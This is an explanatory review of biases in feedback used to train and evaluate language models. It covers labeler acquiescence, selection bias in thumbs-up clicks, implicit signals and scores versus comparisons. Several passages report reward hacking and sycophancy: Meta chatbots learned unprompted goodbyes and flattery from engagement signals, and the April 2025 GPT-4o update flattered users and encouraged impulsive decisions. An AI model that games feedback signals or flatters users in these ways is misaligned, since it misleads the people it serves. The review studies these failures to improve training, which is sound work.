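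Hill and Roberts (2025) corrected their surveys of political claims, which had at first seemed to agree, because the survey vendor had coded the missing education level of 14 respondents as −3105. Without them the result reversed, and respondents who reported postgraduate degrees acquiesced most. In August 2025 other researchers repeated the experiment on the same online platform and on a better-screened panel. Acquiescence averaged about 12 percentage points on the original platform and 5 on the better panel, where it had no link with education. The most likely explanation is that some careless or dishonest respondents had claimed degrees they didn't have. Attention checks only partly solved the problem.

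The difference between 12 points and 5 is probably more useful to developers who hire labelers than anything about education. It suggests that much of what looks like acquiescence is low effort, and that it depends on where the labelers come from.

Acquiescence increases approvals when the question is about approving and rejections when it is about rejecting. In the threshold model it adds the same amount, a, to the inclination to say yes in both cases:

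P(approve) = σ(r − t + a)

P(reject) = σ(u − r + a)

Reluctance to condemn an answer, by contrast, favors it under either wording. For a borderline answer, on which unbiased labelers would split evenly, the table shows the effect of shifting labelers' inclinations by 0.5.

| Tendency | Yes to "approve?" | Yes to "reject?" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Acquiescence | 62% | 62% | 124% |
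| Reluctance to condemn, under both questions | 62% | 38% | 100% |
| Reluctance to condemn, only when asked to reject | 50% | 38% | 88% |

The answers in the third row would pass any test of complementarity, even though the labelers are too lenient. If a developer counts a "no" to rejection as approval and averages the two wordings, acquiescence cancels out and the estimate returns to 50%. General leniency doesn't cancel out, so the estimate stays at 62%.

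Opposite biases can also hide each other. Rugg's total of 79% shows a net bias toward "no", but some of his respondents may still have been acquiescing. If a was 0.3, for example, the thresholds were really 1.54 apart instead of 0.94, because acquiescence had offset part of the distance.

Researchers haven't settled when people lean toward yes and when toward no. In a 1974 market research experiment with statements such as "I fully understand unit pricing labels in stores", people agreed with the positive wording more readily than they disagreed with the negative one for seven of twelve statements. Plausibly, people lean toward yes when they are unsure and the statement commits them to little, and toward no when yes means imposing or endorsing something. If so, a labeler who doesn't know the subject might say yes to both "Is this accurate?" and "Is this inaccurate?", while labelers would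 say yes too rarely to "Should this be blocked?" Survey researchers often avoid agree/disagree questions by offering answers specific to the item, such as a scale from very clear to very unclear.

### When the judge is a language model

Developers now ask AI judges many yes-or-no questions, often covering dozens of items in one conversation to save money. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested whether a model's earlier verdicts affect its next one. Twelve models judged computer code, forum comments and meals, seeing each item either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts. In 15.3% of the comparisons, the model's usual verdict on an item changed when earlier verdicts preceded it. Earlier verdicts that were mostly "no" had about 1.5 times as much effect as those that were mostly "yes".

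To test whether the word "no" or the act of rejecting caused this, Temkit replaced "Is this code production-ready?" with "Should this code be rejected?", so that "no" now meant approval. If the word was responsible, histories full of "no" would still have the larger effect, but if rejecting was responsible, histories full of "yes" would.

Temkit ran this version on only two small models, with 21 pieces of code each. For GPT-4.1 Nano, the effect of a "no" history was 1.41 times that of a "yes" history under the original question and 1.12 times under the flipped one. For Llama 3.2 3B, the ratios were 1.11 and 0.98. Nano's ratios fit an effect of the word, and Llama's come closer to fitting an effect of rejecting. But none of the four ratios differed significantly from 1 (p-values ranged from 0.35 to 0.91), so the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

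Even the direction of the general effect is doubtful. Temkit says a history of "no" pushes models toward "no", but by the paper's own formula, the negative average score after such histories means that "no" became less common. In a separate test on code, the probability of "yes" also rose after both kinds of history. The ratios above use only the size of the shifts, so they don't depend on the direction.

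Temkit also did not check whether approvals and rejections of the same code add up to 100%. The paper cites other work in which language models leaned toward "no" in English, the opposite of the human tendency to say "yes", and in which yes-or-no formats produced more negative verdicts than continuous scales. If that holds for current models, a developer who replaces human labelers with an AI judge may reverse the bias rather than remove it.

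### People judging text

None of the survey experiments above involved people judging AI outputs. The closest parallel is a set of twelve split ballots that *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) analyzed together. In these, 1,619 Dutch speakers read a text, such as an appeal for organ donors, a credit card promotion or an epilepsy foundation's magazine, and then rated it. Depending on the version of the survey, they said how far they agreed that the text was, for example, "personal", how far they agreed that it was "impersonal", or where it fell on a scale between the two.

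For five of the thirteen word pairs, people disagreed with the negative word more readily than they agreed with the positive one. On a scale of roughly seven points, they rated texts 0.59 points more personal when the question asked how impersonal the texts were, and 0.67 points simpler when it asked how complicated they were. The other eight pairs, including clear/unclear and interesting/uninteresting, showed no reliable difference, although the average difference was in the same direction for all thirteen. Results varied a lot between experiments. For personal/impersonal, Kamoen and colleagues expect 80% of new studies to find a difference between −0.45 and 1.63 points.

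Like labelers, these participants formed an opinion on the spot about something they had just read. But they used agreement scales instead of yes-or-no verdicts, and the texts they read were written by people, not AI. Most of the samples also consisted of whoever the student researchers could recruit.

More knowledgeable labelers may be less sensitive to wording. In 2014 Holleman and colleagues varied the wording of 16 statements on a website that helped voters in Utrecht find a matching party, and analyzed the answers of 31,112 users. Using words such as "ban" instead of "allow" had a small average effect (d = 0.13), perhaps partly because users answered on a five-point scale. The effect was 0.39 among users with the least education and political interest, and 0.06 among those with the most. Expert labelers might be similarly insensitive to wording when they judge answers in their own field,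 but they might not be outside it.

Labelers also work from written guidelines, which could bring the thresholds for approving and rejecting closer together by defining what counts as acceptable. A split ballot, which gives each wording to a different half of the labelers, would show whether the guidelines do this. For an answer of middling quality, about 200 labelers per wording would give an 80% chance of detecting a 14-point gap, the average in Holleman's meta-analysis. The test would have been easy to run on InstructGPT's labeling form by replacing the "fails" box with a "follows" box for half the labelers.

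## Volunteered thumbs up, thumbs down and silence

Labelers answer every question a developer gives them, but chatbot users can ignore the thumbs up and thumbs down buttons under a reply, and nearly always do. Volunteered feedback is therefore skewed by who responds and when. Even if every click is honest, dissatisfied users may click more often than satisfied ones.

### From clicks to quality

Let q be the share of answers that satisfy the user. Let s₊ be the share of satisfied users who click thumbs up, and s₋ the share of dissatisfied users who click thumbs down. The ratio of the two response rates is

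κ = s₋ / s₊

Thumbs up then make up q × s₊ of all answers, and thumbs down make up (1 − q) × s₋. Dividing the second by the first gives

thumbs down ÷ thumbs up = κ(1 − q) / q

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 80% satisfy the user. If 1% of satisfied users and 4% of dissatisfied users click, κ is 4. The 8,000 satisfied users leave 80 thumbs up, and the 2,000 dissatisfied users leave 80 thumbs down. The developer sees 50% approval even though 80% of users are satisfied, and ten times as much traffic would give the same 50%.

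On the logarithmic scale of the Bradley-Terry model, the error is a constant shift:

log(visible odds of approval) = log(q / (1 − q)) − log κ

A κ of 4 lowers the result by 1.39, which is more than the gap of 0.94 between "allow" and "forbid" in Rugg's poll. As long as κ stays the same, a better version of the chatbot gets a higher visible approval rate, so a developer can use clicks to compare versions. Comparing different tasks is riskier because κ can differ between them. If coding help satisfies 90% of users with a κ of 6, its visible approval is 60%. If role-play satisfies 70% with a κ of 1, its visible approval is 70%, so it looks better than coding help even though it satisfies a smaller share of users.

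Unfortunately, the clicks don't reveal κ. All three products in this table would get 80 thumbs up and 80 thumbs down from 10,000 answers.

| Users satisfied (q) | Satisfied users who click | Dissatisfied users who click | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 4% | 4 |
| 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1 |
| 20% | 4% | 1% | 0.25 |

A developer has two counts and three unknowns, so any correction needs information from somewhere else.

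### A correction and its assumptions

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) supplies that information as prior assumptions about how users behave. Its method sorts conversations into topics, estimates the quality of each topic from its clicks, and weights the topics by their share of all conversations instead of their share of clicks. The model is hierarchical and Bayesian, so it uses data from other topics to help estimate the quality of those with few clicks. Weighting by topic can't correct for dissatisfied users clicking more often within a topic, so the model also assumes that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that κ is around 2.5.

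To test this on data where the true quality was known, the researchers took 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback, counted those that GPT-4 had scored 7 or higher out of 10 as good, and simulated the clicks. They gave each topic its own response rate and its own κ between 1 and 10. They dropped about half of the answers because the clustering software could not place them in a topic. The true share of good answers was 62.5%.

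| Method | Estimated share of good answers |
|---|---|
| Raw share of thumbs up | 26% |
| Weighting by topic, no κ | 36% |
| One pair of response rates for all topics | 85% |
| Separate response rates for each topic, vague assumptions | 30% |
| Separate response rates for each topic, specific assumptions | 55% |

The last method's 95% interval ran from 38% to 72%. In 50 repetitions with freshly simulated clicks, the interval contained the true value every time, but it was typically about 40 points wide. When satisfied and dissatisfied users responded equally often, the correction increased the error from 2.5 points for the raw share to 12.5.

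The simulation was also an easy test, because its response rates for satisfied users averaged 7%, exactly where the prior assumption was centered, and every simulated click was accurate. With a real product, the developer would have to choose the assumptions. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest assuming that about half of all answers are good, so that κ is roughly the number of thumbs down divided by the number of thumbs up. But putting this κ back into the formula gives (1 − q)/q = 1, so q is 50% for any product. They reply that their priors are wide enough to allow for a wrong guess. Wide priors do make the interval reflect the uncertainty, but the middle of the estimate still comes from the guess.

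They also recommend checking the result against a small set of conversations that people have judged, which is probably the better remedy. If labelers judged 400 randomly chosen conversations and found 80% good, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. The developer could then work out κ from the clicks and keep using it until the interface or the users changed. However, this only works if the labelers' threshold for a good answer is close to the users' threshold.

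### When only approval leaves a trace

Some signals have no negative version. A user who copies an answer into a document presumably liked it, but one who doesn't copy it may have disliked it or simply had no use for a copy. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to train reward models on such data. They treat a copy as the product of two things, satisfaction and a readiness to act on it. If a is the chance that a satisfied user copies the answer, then

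P(satisfied, given no copy) = q(1 − a) / (1 − qa)

Suppose 80% of answers satisfy the user, and dissatisfied users never copy an answer. Perhaps 90% of satisfied users copy answers to factual questions, so an uncopied factual answer has a 29% chance of having satisfied its user. Perhaps 10% copy answers in casual conversation, so the chance there is 78%. A developer who labels every uncopied answer as bad would usually be right about factual answers but wrong about casual conversation.

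Their method, ImplicitRM, trains one model to estimate satisfaction and another to estimate readiness to act. It uses both estimates to count each uncopied answer as partly good and partly bad, retrains the models on those proportions, and repeats. Wang and colleagues tested it on three public datasets by hiding the original labels and simulating which answers users would act on. On UltraFeedback, the reward model explained 52% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 48% for the best rival method and 15% for treating silence as rejection. ImplicitRM's advantage over treating silence as rejection shrank as more satisfied users acted.

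Wang and colleagues prove that the training objective is unbiased if the estimated proportions are correct. This condition is hard to meet because the data contain only copies. If users copy a kind of answer 8% of the time, 80% of them may be satisfied and 10% of those copy it, or 10% may be satisfied and 80% of those copy it. The method also assumes that a copy always indicates approval, which they name as a limitation. As with the Bayesian correction, the clicks in the test came from a simulator, so neither method has yet been shown to recover the opinions of real users.

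Meta tried the simpler approach on real users. In its AI chat app, people can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, called a "Love" reaction. They do this for about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart, and labeled every reply without one as 0. They preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts had the strongest link with whether users kept using the app. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For the same increase in thumbs up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs down they were 7% lower.

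The model predicted hearts very well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often real users gave hearts. Han and colleagues then added the model to the reward for training a chatbot, alongside existing reward models for helpfulness and safety, and compared the results on at least a million prompts per version.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
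|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot's tone also became noticeably more cheerful.

Users tend to leave a heart when a conversation ends well, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so training on hearts rewarded goodbyes. The chatbot trained hardest on hearts sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and it answered one user's repeated gibberish with one farewell after another. By Wang and colleagues' formula, the chance of a heart is satisfaction multiplied by readiness to act. A chatbot can raise that chance by giving better answers or by steering the conversation to the point where people tend to leave hearts.

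The labels also counted against refusals, because people seldom love a reply that refuses their request, even when it should. Filtering the data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. They also found that the heart model was poor at telling factual from non-factual replies, and they advise against using it alone because it mainly captures a positive tone.

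### Approval at the end of the conversation

A second team at Meta found the same pattern in a different product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained other models to predict several user signals, including hearts, thumbs and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, but concluded that these predictors were too easy to exploit to serve as a direct reward for reinforcement learning.

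One reason was that users typically gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where phrases like "have a good night" are common, so the models learned to favor flattery. Another was that users often gave no thumbs up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question but gave one to the concrete answer that followed, which taught the models to give a wordy answer instead of asking a question. This fits the study of hearts, where both chatbots trained on the signal asked about half as many follow-up questions as before.

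The ratio of positive to negative feedback also varied a lot between tasks such as romantic role-play and image generation. As the formula for κ shows, such a difference can come from the quality of the answers or from users' habits. A reward model can predict the feedback fairly well by recognizing the task, without judging the answer. The reward models also relied too much on the user's mood in earlier turns.

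Nie and colleagues therefore used trained annotators' comparisons as the main reward. They kept predictions of thumbs up and of continued conversation only as extra scores for choosing which answers to use as training examples. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch still increased engagement. This doesn't prove that using the clicks directly would have done worse, because they report no experiment that isolated this choice.

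In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI released the update by April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes involving memory and newer data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback sometimes favors more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

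OpenAI's tests before release had not caught the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in small trials seemed to like the new model, although some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. Such user trials have the same weakness as thumbs ratings, because both measure whether people are pleased at the time.

OpenAI had changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Nie and colleagues regard the flattery their own models learned from the ends of conversations as the same problem. Their explanation is plausible, but OpenAI's account doesn't cover when users clicked.

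### Trainers who reward, trainers who punish

Robotics researchers studied what people mean by giving no feedback well before chatbots had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In their experiments, a person watches an agent act and can reward it, punish it or do nothing. Early algorithms treated the feedback as a number to maximize and counted doing nothing as zero.

*Learning Something from Nothing* describes user studies in which some trainers were more likely to give explicit rewards and others explicit punishments. A trainer may withhold a reward to signal a failure, or withhold a punishment to signal that the agent is behaving correctly (Peng, Loftin and colleagues, 2015). Silence can therefore have opposite meanings, as the invented figures in this table illustrate.

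| Trainer | Silent after a correct action | Silent after a wrong action | What silence suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | 20% | 90% | Wrong, by 4.5 to 1 |
| Mostly punishes | 90% | 20% | Correct, by 4.5 to 1 |
| Half of each, pooled | 55% | 55% | Nothing |

An algorithm that treats the two kinds of trainer alike loses the information in their silence, but one that learns each trainer's habits can recover it. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin et al., 2014) presents two algorithms that do this. In a simple task where each action gets its own feedback, both learned faster from human trainers than algorithms that treated the feedback as numbers.

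Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, had 26 people teach an agent to play Pac-Man. The usefulness of their feedback depended on the instructions they were given and on how the algorithm interpreted silence. The human teachers also got better results than a program that judged every move against one known winning strategy, perhaps because they didn't discourage other ways of winning.

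Silence is much less informative in a chat product, where almost all users are silent. In the example where 1% of satisfied users and 4% of dissatisfied ones click, a user's silence raises the chance that they were satisfied from 80% to only 80.5%. The methods from robotics could help with a user who clicks often enough to show a habit, but few users do.

The direction of the asymmetry also varies by setting. In *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, Akalin and Loutfi (2021) report that human teachers tend to give more reward than punishment. Morandi and Viswanathan expect chatbot users to do the reverse, with κ typically between 1.5 and 6. A person teaching a robot may want to encourage it, while a user who gets a bad answer has a reason to complain. Whatever the reason, developers shouldn't reuse a value of κ from one setting in another.

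### Praise that fades

Trainers also give less feedback as learning progresses. They may be getting bored, but they may also be responding to changes in the learner's behavior. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that the same action can get praise or punishment depending on what came before it. Participants recruited on Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, they moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to treats.

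For two rounds, the scripted dog behaved badly (walking through the green), acceptably (taking a detour) or well (taking the shortest clean route), depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the detour. For the first step of that round, participants gave an average of +9.8 if the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had already been taking the detour and −10.8 if it had behaved well.

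MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage of an action:

advantage = value of the action − average value of the agent's current behavior

Suppose a dog can take a bad route worth 1, a detour worth 2 or the best route worth 3. The detour's advantage, meaning its value minus that of the dog's usual route, is +1 if the dog usually takes the bad route and −1 if it usually takes the best. As the dog adopts the best route, that route's advantage falls to zero, so praise fades even though the route is as good as ever. An algorithm that treats praise as a measure of quality would lower its estimate of the route and might unlearn it. The COACH algorithm instead treats feedback as an advantage and changes nothing when there is no feedback. Its developers used it to teach a physical robot five behaviors.

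The formula doesn't fit all of the results. A dog that had always taken the detour was doing no better or worse than before, so its advantage was zero, but it got the lowest average score. Participants may have been punishing the lack of progress, or judging the dog partly against a fixed standard, the shortest route.

If chatbot users behave similarly, their thresholds will rise as the product improves. They would give a thumbs up less often to answers they have come to expect, and would start giving a thumbs down to answers that once seemed fine. Visible approval could then stay flat or fall while quality rose, and a κ measured a year earlier would no longer be correct. Results from a virtual dog are weak evidence about chatbot users, but a developer could test this by showing the same old answers to new and experienced users.

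### Is user feedback too noisy to learn from?

Everything so far assumes that people know whether an answer was good. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when they don't. Small language models did tasks for simulated users and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In a customer service test, the customers could see the conversation but not whether the agent had completed the task. A separate model interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

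In a shopping test, where users knew the outcome, one version of the reaction reader treated polite thanks for the attempt as approval, and three of the five models that learned from it collapsed. A later version used only clear verdicts and discarded silence and vague replies. For two weeks, four of its five models stayed close to the level of models trained on the true outcome. Few failures were mistaken for successes, but by day 60 the four models had faded to the level of models that judged their own work, apparently because discarding unclear reactions left too few verdicts to learn from.

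In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi had a language model rewrite answers that users had complained about in real conversations, either with or without the complaint. A reward model gave higher scores to the rewrites written without the complaint, which suggested that user feedback was too noisy to be of much use for training.

In a September 2026 reply, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend blame the AI judge. They inserted errors, such as a swapped cause and effect, into 2,000 answers to difficult questions and wrote feedback matching the errors. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. But when an AI judge compared the two rewrites, it chose the one written without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the one written with it in 27.2%, and called the rest ties.

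Some of those preferences were reasonable, since both rewrites had often fixed the error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked at the cases where only the rewrite with feedback had fixed it. The judge picked that rewrite just 54.6% of the time. When the feedback was a complaint from a real conversation, the judge picked it 34% of the time for Gemini's rewrites and 54% for a smaller model's. Rewrites without feedback had more style changes and fewer substantive ones, and the judge seems to have rewarded the style.

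The figures for real conversations are less certain than the others. An AI judge also decided whether each rewrite had fixed the problem, and it agreed well with human checkers on the inserted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on the real complaints (0.24). The researchers had also removed complaints that reflected personal taste, which left about half. The 54.6% is therefore the stronger evidence, and it is enough to show that a judge's preference for the other rewrite doesn't prove that feedback is useless.

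The model used this written feedback to repair a single answer, without any training. In one experiment, the feedback stated only that the answer was wrong, which is close to a thumbs down. Gemini then fixed 3.4 percentage points more errors than without feedback, and the smaller model fixed 10.3 points more. Full explanations added 9.3 and 31.6 points. A bare rejection can help a model repair an answer even when the totals of thumbs up and thumbs down don't accurately measure how good its answers are overall.

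## Scores versus comparisons and rankings

A labeler who scores one answer 6 out of 7 and another 4 may still choose the second in a direct comparison. A developer can use scores to predict the result of a comparison if procedure invariance holds, meaning that both formats put the answers in the same order. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that procedure invariance can fail, and tests on AI outputs have found frequent mismatches between the two formats.

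### How labelers use the scale

A score depends on the labeler's response style as well as on the answer. A simple model is

score = a + b × quality + error

where a is the labeler's leniency and b is how widely the labeler spreads scores. When one labeler scores both answers, leniency cancels out:

score(A) − score(B) = b × (quality of A − quality of B) + error

Suppose a strict labeler would score answer A 5 and answer B 4, while a lenient labeler would score them 7 and 6. Both prefer A. But if the strict labeler scores only A and the lenient one scores only B, B gets the higher score. Comparisons avoid this problem because every labeler sees both answers. They also give each labeler an equal vote, while an average of scores gives more influence to people who use the whole scale.

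Leniency matters less when evaluators judge similar sets of answers. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test of language models on executives' decisions, the ten harshest and the ten most lenient evaluators ranked the models in the same order.

Scales are also coarse. A labeler who finds A slightly better than B may give both a 6, and the developer then records a tie.

### Preferences that reverse

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between pairs of bets and later to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets were worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Of 173 participants, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen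 the safer one.

The usual explanation is that because a price is in dollars, people setting one start from the dollar prize and don't adjust enough for the odds. This is another form of compatibility, in which people give more weight to the features that match the kind of answer requested. A seven-point quality scale doesn't match any feature of an AI answer as directly, so the explanation applies only loosely to ratings on that scale.

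Christopher Hsee's work on joint and separate evaluation is closer to what labelers do. In a 1996 experiment, he asked people how much they would pay for secondhand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover.

| What people saw | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| One dictionary | $24 | $20 |
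| Both dictionaries | $19 | $27 |

Everyone named a price, so the type of answer can't explain this reversal. Hsee's explanation was that some features are hard to judge alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect.

Some features of an AI answer are easy to judge on their own, and others are easier to judge by comparison. A labeler who reads one list of a drug's side effects will notice a spelling mistake but may not know whether the list's six items are complete. The list looks incomplete if the labeler also sees one with nine items. Scoring single answers may therefore give more weight to polish, and comparing them may give more weight to completeness. Comparing answers also makes unimportant differences, such as a more confident tone, easier to see.

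### The first large test on AI answers

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected scores and pairwise comparisons of the same answers from people and from an AI judge, GPT-3.5. Alpaca-7B, a small language model, wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5 gave 24,600 scores from 1 to 7 and judged 46,500 pairs. For 500 of the pairs, workers on Mechanical Turk also gave 4,000 scores and 2,000 comparisons. Thirteen of the workers only scored answers, and another 13 only compared them.

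The researchers turned the scores into comparisons by treating the answer with the higher score as the preferred one and equal scores as a tie. They then checked whether each result matched the direct comparison, which also allowed ties.

| Result for a pair | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format, preference in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
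| Opposite preferences | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The paper's main finding is that the formats disagree about 60% of the time, but most of these disagreements involve a tie in one format. For people, the two formats gave opposite preferences in only 14.2% of all pairs, though this is about a third of the pairs in which both formats produced a preference. A developer who drops ties before training would lose many pairs and have conflicting labels for about a third of the rest.

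It is less clear how much of the disagreement comes from the format. Bansal and colleagues found that one worker's comparison matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. By the same measure, scores and comparisons agreed 63% of the time. Different people did the scoring and the comparing, so ordinary disagreement between people could account for much of the mismatch. The format probably had some effect too, because the 63% figure comes from pooling three workers' labels in each format, and pooled labels should agree better than a single worker's.

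Scores and comparisons disagreed more often when the two answers had close scores. Among pairs with different scores, the average gap was 1.58 points when the comparison favored the higher-scored answer and 1.28 when it favored the lower-scored one.

In a further test, judges scored two answers side by side on the same seven-point scale. These scores implied a different order from separate scores in 58% of 500 pairs. The test resembles Hsee's experiment because only the presence of the other answer changed. However, the researchers didn't measure how often a second round of separate scores would have differed from the first.

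### Dense answers and accurate answers

Bansal and colleagues also asked some workers to explain their judgments. They report that for a particular pair of answers, people scored the denser one higher but preferred the more accurate one in a direct comparison. Hsee's account could explain this, because a factual error is easier to notice when the other answer contradicts it.

Their most detailed example supports the opposite conclusion, though. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people and the word "peeling". Neither of the two answers contained a blank. One was a short question about who was better at peeling oranges, and the other was a rambling story in which one person asks for a sip of juice. Two of the three workers who compared them preferred the story, and one of these two called the short question "kind of boring in comparison". The workers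 who scored each answer on its own checked it against the instructions, and gave the short question a 4 and the story a 2.

In this example, the people who compared the answers focused on how they differed, while the people who scored them focused on how each one departed from the instructions. The explanations cover only 50 instructions, too few to show that either format consistently leads people to favor density or accuracy. In the larger sample of comparisons, the preferred and unpreferred answers both averaged 49.5 words.

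### Evaluations that favor their own format

The format also affected which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca generated 64 answers, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. People then judged the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. The table shows how much more often Alpaca won when each reward model picked its answer than when the answer was picked at random.

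| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared answers | Gain when people scored answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | +5.3 points | +5.0 points |
| Comparisons | +11.2 points | +4.3 points |

The reward model trained on comparisons seemed about twice as useful as the one trained on scores when people compared answers, but this advantage disappeared when they scored answers. The paper describes each evaluation format as favoring the reward model trained in that format, but with 553 instructions, the 0.7-point difference under scoring could easily be due to chance.

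The pattern was clearer when the researchers used a different reward model, RoBERTa-Large, and had GPT-3.5 judge the results. When GPT-3.5 scored responses, the version trained on scores won 47.7% of the time and the version trained on comparisons won 42.0%. When it compared responses, the version trained on comparisons led by 47.3% to 43.9%. Training on scores normally uses a different loss function from training on comparisons, which could have caused the difference. But when the researchers converted the scores into pairs and used the same loss for both, each version still did better when judged in the format it was trained on.

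A developer who trains a model on comparisons and tests it with more comparisons may therefore overestimate the improvement. Scoring a sample of the same answers would show whether the improvement depends on the feedback format.

### The same people in both formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same people both score and compare answers, which removed one of the main uncertainties in the earlier study. They recruited 33 graduate students in computer science and took 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Two students judged each pair. Each student scored the answers one by one from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, said which answer was better and by how much, or that they had no preference.

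| Labels compared | Same verdict | Opposite preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, both scoring | 54% | 14% |
| Two people, both comparing | 59% | 19% |
| One person, scoring and comparing | 60% | 12% |

Changing the format altered the verdict about as often as changing the person did, but it caused fewer outright reversals. Some of these changes would probably have happened anyway, because people don't always give the same answer twice. Nobody repeated a task in the same format, so it is unknown how much of the difference was due to the format itself.

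The students also disagreed about mostly different pairs in each format. Only about 25% of the pairs that caused strong disagreement in either format did so in both. Collecting more labels in one format would therefore not reveal which pairs are difficult in the other.

### Are comparisons more reliable?

Developers often prefer comparisons to scores because they expect labelers to find comparisons easier and to agree with each other more. The idea goes back at least to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that people are better at telling two things apart than at giving either one an absolute value.

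Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparisons gave better data than scores. Students chose the same answer slightly more often when comparing, but they also contradicted each other more often. When the labels included how much better an answer was, students agreed slightly more when scoring (a weighted kappa of 0.48) than when comparing (0.43).

Other studies favor comparisons. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) converted people's scores for image captions into comparisons and found that agreement between raters ranged from 70% to 100%. When raters directly compared two images with their captions, most agreed completely.

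Labelers can agree and still be wrong, since the same irrelevant feature can sway them all. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore tested how well lawyers could recover a known order of quality. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents for 30 tasks, with instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate. Fifty-one practicing lawyers then judged the documents, using comparisons for some tasks and expert-written scoring checklists for others.

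The lawyers favored the document intended to be better in 66.9% of comparisons. When they used checklists, that document scored higher 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes versus 4.7 for a checklist.

However, the better documents also tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker document in some pairs to reverse which one was longer, and had returning lawyers judge 300 of the new pairs. They estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better documents was associated with length. Removing that part would leave comparisons at about 56%, only slightly ahead of the checklists. The checklists' own link with length could also be distorting this result. But a legal analysis may be longer because it covers more of the relevant issues, so a preference for length isn't always a mistake.

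The study also doesn't show how comparisons would perform against a single overall score. A checklist covers only the qualities its writers thought of, and about three quarters of the checks on individual criteria gave the same points to two documents of different quality.

The strongest evidence against comparisons comes from tests of AI judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers and rewrote the one the judge had liked less to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing its facts. The rewrite changed the judge's preference about 35% of the time when the judge compared the two answers, but only about 9% of the time when it scored each one separately.

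A judge that gives nearly everything the same score would also rarely change its preference, so Tripathi and colleagues checked whether scores could detect real differences. They used answers that broke one, two or three formatting instructions. Judges usually identified the compliant answer, whether they scored answers or compared them. When the researchers made the faulty answer more assertive, accuracy hardly changed for scores but fell sharply for comparisons, especially when the faulty answer broke only one or two instructions.

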